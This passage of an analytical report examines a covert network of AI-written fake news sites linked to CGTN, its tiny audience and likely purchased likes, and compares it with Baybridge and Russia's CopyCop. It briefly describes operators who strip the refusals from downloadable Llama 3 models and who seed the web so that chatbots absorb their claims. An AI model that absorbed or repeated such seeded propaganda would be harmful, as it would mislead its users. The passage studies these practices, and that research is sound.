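Domino Theory reports that only some of the sites were still active after Viginum's announcement, but doesn't specify which. According to *Le Monde*, Actu Méridien had by then been inactive for several months, and most of its articles dated from before the end of February 2026. Viginum's publication therefore can't have caused the site's inactivity. Graphika's August 2025 report doesn't seem to have been the immediate cause either, because the site kept publishing for about half a year afterwards.

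It is unclear whether any of the American companies whose services the network used took action against it. Graphika's report mentions no removals. Its download page advertises a "full takedown timeline with platform-level data", which suggests that platforms removed the accounts, but the report contains no such timeline. The page also advertises other material missing from the report, including raw behavioural data, so the wording is probably standard advertising for Graphika's reports.

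Domino Theory mentions no action against the network by Meta, X or OpenAI either. It does cite a February 2026 OpenAI report about an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI evidently looks for this kind of misuse, but Domino Theory doesn't connect that account to the network.

Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI could probably find out more about who ran the network than Graphika or Viginum did. Google and Meta know who opened the advertising accounts, Amazon knows who paid for its services, and OpenAI could search its records for the exact DALL-E prompts found in the sites' code. These companies' records could show whether the project manager worked alone and whether the bills went to CGTN.

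Domino Theory also includes no response from CGTN or the Chinese government. CGTN could clarify several points, including whether the project manager was acting on instructions.

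## How few people it reached, and what that says about AI in propaganda

### Followers, likes and views

The network's active Facebook pages each had 3,000 to 6,000 followers in 2025, but most of their posts got almost no likes, shares or comments. Its accounts on Instagram, Mastodon, Threads and X had only dozens of followers. Graphika concluded that the accounts got no organic engagement, meaning unpaid reactions from real users.

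Actu Méridien's page briefly looked like an exception. Two posts from late March and early April 2025 got 1,400 and 2,000 likes, but by the last week of April, each new post got exactly one. Real audiences usually drift away gradually, and some stories do better than others. Graphika suspected artificial amplification, such as likes bought from a company that runs fake accounts. Advertising could also explain part of the pattern, since at least three of the Facebook pages ran ads, and a page can look popular until its advertising budget runs out.

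Viginum's figures, which *Le Monde* reported in June 2026, make it more likely that the likes were fake. On the most-liked posts, 39% of the likes came from users in Burundi who did nothing on the platform except react favourably to Chinese pages. Domino Theory says only that they "primarily" engaged with Chinese content. French is an official language in Burundi, so ads for a French-language page could have reached real people there, but real people would presumably also have liked things unrelated to China. If the post with 2,000 likes was typical, about 780 of its likes came from Burundi.

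The operators bought ads on Facebook and Threads aimed at 89 countries, mostly in French-speaking Africa. The targeting is much better evidence of the French site's intended readers than its language alone. Even with the ads, the network never got beyond about 15,000 views, which is probably the count for its most successful post or article, though *Le Monde*'s wording is ambiguous. On social media, a view usually means only that something appeared on a screen.

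The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that studies online manipulation, spent €252 on a test campaign with sponsored posts on five platforms and got 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 inauthentic comments. At that rate, 15,000 views would cost about €18. The comparison is rough because prices differ between platforms and countries, but it gives no reason to think CGTN spent much on promotion. The centre also found that Facebook left most purchased engagement in place, so fake likes on Actu Méridien's early posts could easily have survived until Graphika counted them.

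The network did better in searches on X. For certain topics related to China, posts from Newspaperamigo and KhabarAsia appeared among the top results, near those of official Chinese accounts. Someone searching for those topics would have seen what looked like an independent outlet agreeing with Beijing. But this matters only if people search for them, and the posts still got almost no reaction.

### Website visits and chatbots

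Likes and followers are poor measures of how many people read a website. Someone who finds an article through a search engine leaves no public trace, and the operators had paid for software to improve Actu Méridien's search ranking. Google tags on their pages recorded visits, so the operators could probably see their traffic. Graphika had no access to those records and published no traffic figures.

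Similar sites give little reason to expect a large hidden readership. Charon looked up 12 French-language sites on SimilarWeb, which estimates website traffic. The sites belong to Baybridge, his name for the network around the firms Haixun and Haimai. SimilarWeb had no data on any of the 12 sites, which usually means a site has too few visitors for an estimate.

LLMs are another possible audience. They learn from text collected from the web, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so an article that nobody reads could still influence what a chatbot tells its users. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future reports that this is a stated aim of John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the Russian network CopyCop. The company warns that an LLM can treat a claim as confirmed if several apparently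 separate sites repeat it.

CGTN's network was well suited to getting its articles into AI training data, whether or not anyone planned it. Companies that prepare this data often remove identical copies of a text, but ten rewritten versions of one article are harder to recognise as duplicates.

Whether the method works is much less clear. Charon looked for evidence that popular AI tools had taken in content from updatenews.info, the site that supplied most of Baybridge's French articles, and found no direct sign of it. Most of the tools had no information about the site or did not rate it as credible. He could not rule out that the tools pick up some of its claims from the many sites that copied it.

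Another reason to doubt that the CGTN network had much effect on chatbots is that CGTN's original articles are already on the open web, on a far better-known site. A summary adds little for a model that has already processed the original. The summary does come from a source that the model may not identify as Chinese state media, but each one linked to CGTN.

### Does low cost make up for weak results?

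One view is that the network's poor results hardly matter, because AI has made this kind of propaganda so cheap to produce. A broadcaster that wanted fake news sites in four languages once needed people who could write in each. Now one program can supply the text for all the sites, and adding a fifth language takes very little work. An operator can accept dozens of failures if a single success is valuable enough, and can try again whenever a better model comes out.

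Viginum warned of China's growing skill at automating such sites with LLMs, even though this attempt had attracted so few people. Domino Theory expects Beijing to exploit AI further as AI output becomes harder to distinguish from authentic material. It cites a March 2026 report in which Meta described operators using AI to make personas and content more convincing.

In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) argue that AI has made influence operations faster and larger without making them much better or more influential. They start from a January 2023 forecast by researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, who expected generative AI to bring more operators, bigger campaigns, and messages that were more persuasive and harder to detect.

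Sadek and Fulde-Hardy then review nine operations that promoted Russian, Chinese or Indian interests, including the CGTN network. They find that the volume of material grew substantially, but it often had bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters or generic website templates, and it got little engagement from real users. They cite the CGTN network's florid summaries and stray logos as examples of the poor quality. Meta similarly judged AI's impact on disinformation in the 2024 elections "modest and limited in scope", though it had an obvious interest in saying so, since much of that disinformation would have appeared on its own platforms.

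The sample consists of nine operations that investigators caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. Any operation that used AI well enough to avoid detection would be missing. So the evidence supports a claim about known operations better than one about AI propaganda in general.

The other problem is the use of likes and comments to measure reach. Shadow Play, one of the nine, consisted of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with AI-generated voices. By 2023, the channels had published more than 4,500 videos and collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say Shadow Play failed to attract organic engagement, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that looked fake. The operators may well have bought many of the views too. But people often watch videos without commenting, and some of the 120 million views very likely came from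 real people.

Neither problem gives much reason to think the CGTN network reached many people, because it had few views as well as few comments. Its results also show a weakness in the argument from low cost. LLMs made text cheaper, but the operators still had to find readers. They bought advertising and probably likes, and when this support stopped, Actu Méridien's posts went back to one like each. Cheaper text may even make readers harder to attract, because every other operator can publish more as well.

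Getting caught also hurts CGTN's reputation. A French government agency has now publicly identified it as the operator of fake news sites, and critics can bring this up whenever the broadcaster presents itself as a normal news organisation. It is hard to say how much this matters to CGTN, whose links to the Chinese state were never secret, but the damage should be weighed against whatever the network saved on translators.

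### What AI added to CGTN's own services

The LLMs mainly added a choice of tones, along with English summaries that were harder to trace. CGTN had already been publishing in French and Spanish for years, and it could have hidden its name without AI, because anyone can register a domain and invent an outlet.

LLMs also saved labour, although perhaps less than it seems, because CGTN already employed people who wrote in these languages. The greater advantage may have been that somebody in the digital department could run sites in four languages without asking the language services for help. This is a guess, but it fits both the login trace to CGTN Digital and the fact that the operators always started from English.

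CGTN lacked readers, and rewriting an article for "young global citizens" does not help much if none of them see it. Its official French site drew few visitors, and nothing known about the covert sites suggests that they did better.

### Baybridge and Glass Onion

Comparing Falsos Amigos with Baybridge helps separate the quality of the text from other reasons for failure. Baybridge's sites left Chinese state media articles in English and published Russian news in such poor translation that one article referred to a US threat of "the tasks up to 245% for imports from China". In May 2024, the network ran a friendly CGTN article about Xi Jinping's visit to France. The next day it ran a Russian article under a headline saying France had accused Xi of humiliating President Macron.

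Charon blames Baybridge's failure partly on incompetence and partly on these contradictions. The CGTN network largely avoided both problems. It published in its readers' languages and took everything from one broadcaster with a consistent line, yet it still found hardly any readers. The two networks differ in too many ways for a proper test, but the comparison suggests that better translation alone would not have saved Baybridge.

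Charon finds incentives the most convincing explanation. Chinese officials are often judged by things that are easy to count, such as the number of sites, articles and languages. If the people who pay for a campaign never check whether it persuades anyone, a contractor can satisfy them with volume alone, which makes AI very useful even if no foreigner reads the articles.

Graphika describes a good example of this from the commercial networks in *Glass Onion*. In January 2025, a Chinese tea culture institute announced that "overseas official media" had broadcast an interview with its representative. The announcement linked to ten websites, all fake outlets from the same network. The institute may not have known they were fake, but either way, the useful audience for the interview was in China.

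This commercial motive does not apply directly to CGTN, which had no outside client to impress as far as anyone knows, but managers at a state broadcaster also have targets to meet. Likes from Burundi do nothing to persuade people in France, but they would improve the figures in a quarterly report. The operators could also have bought them to make a new page look popular to visitors. Without CGTN's internal records, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

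### CopyCop

CopyCop is the hardest case for the view that AI propaganda reaches nobody. Recorded Future counted at least 200 new CopyCop sites in 2025, on top of 94 aimed at Germany it had reported in February. At least 141 of the new sites posed as French media. The operators probably generate articles with versions of Llama 3, a model anyone can download from Meta, that other developers have modified to remove the built-in refusals. They run the models on their own servers, so no AI company can close their account. According to the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury, Russian military intelligence helped pay for the equipment.

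The articles are no better than CGTN's and sometimes worse. One went online with a note from the model that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future thinks the modifications may have made the model worse at following instructions.

Yet Recorded Future says that CopyCop's targeted stories regularly get high organic engagement and have broken into mainstream political debate. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say the network's posts got minimal engagement, but they also cite Viginum's finding that the network was very visible.

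These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because CopyCop publishes two kinds of material. Most of it is ordinary news that an LLM has rewritten with a pro-Russian slant, which fills the sites and makes them look established. The rest consists of invented scandals, often supported by forged documents or deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI). In one video from April 2025, a fictitious 16-year-old girl accused Armenia's prime minister of sexual abuse. Pro-Russian influencers spread such stories to their followers. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried these original stories or come up on social media, while the rest just republished news.

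Viginum analysed 77 information campaigns that the operation, which it calls Storm-1516, ran between August 2023 and March 2025. That is far fewer than the thousands of articles an LLM can rewrite in a few weeks. The invented stories seem to account for most of CopyCop's reach, while the mass-produced articles mainly make its sites look like real news outlets.

AI contributes to this, since it produces some of the forged videos as well as the filler. But the stories also spread because they are shocking and because people with large followings share them. The CGTN network published cheerful summaries of press briefings, which few people would share, and there is no sign that any influencer promoted them.

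Recorded Future sells tools for monitoring such networks, so it benefits if clients take CopyCop seriously. It infers influence from how far stories travel, as do Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, who found little influence. Neither study tested whether readers changed their minds. A fake scandal can get a million views from people who already believed something similar, or who shared it to mock it.

Some Chinese operators have since turned to more contentious subjects. A June 2026 reading list from Stanford's Hoover Institution includes an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations in American debates about AI. According to the accompanying Axios headline, the operators used ChatGPT to influence the debate over data centres. Many Americans already argue about data centres near their homes, so posts on that subject have a better chance of attracting real users than news of a summit in Astana.
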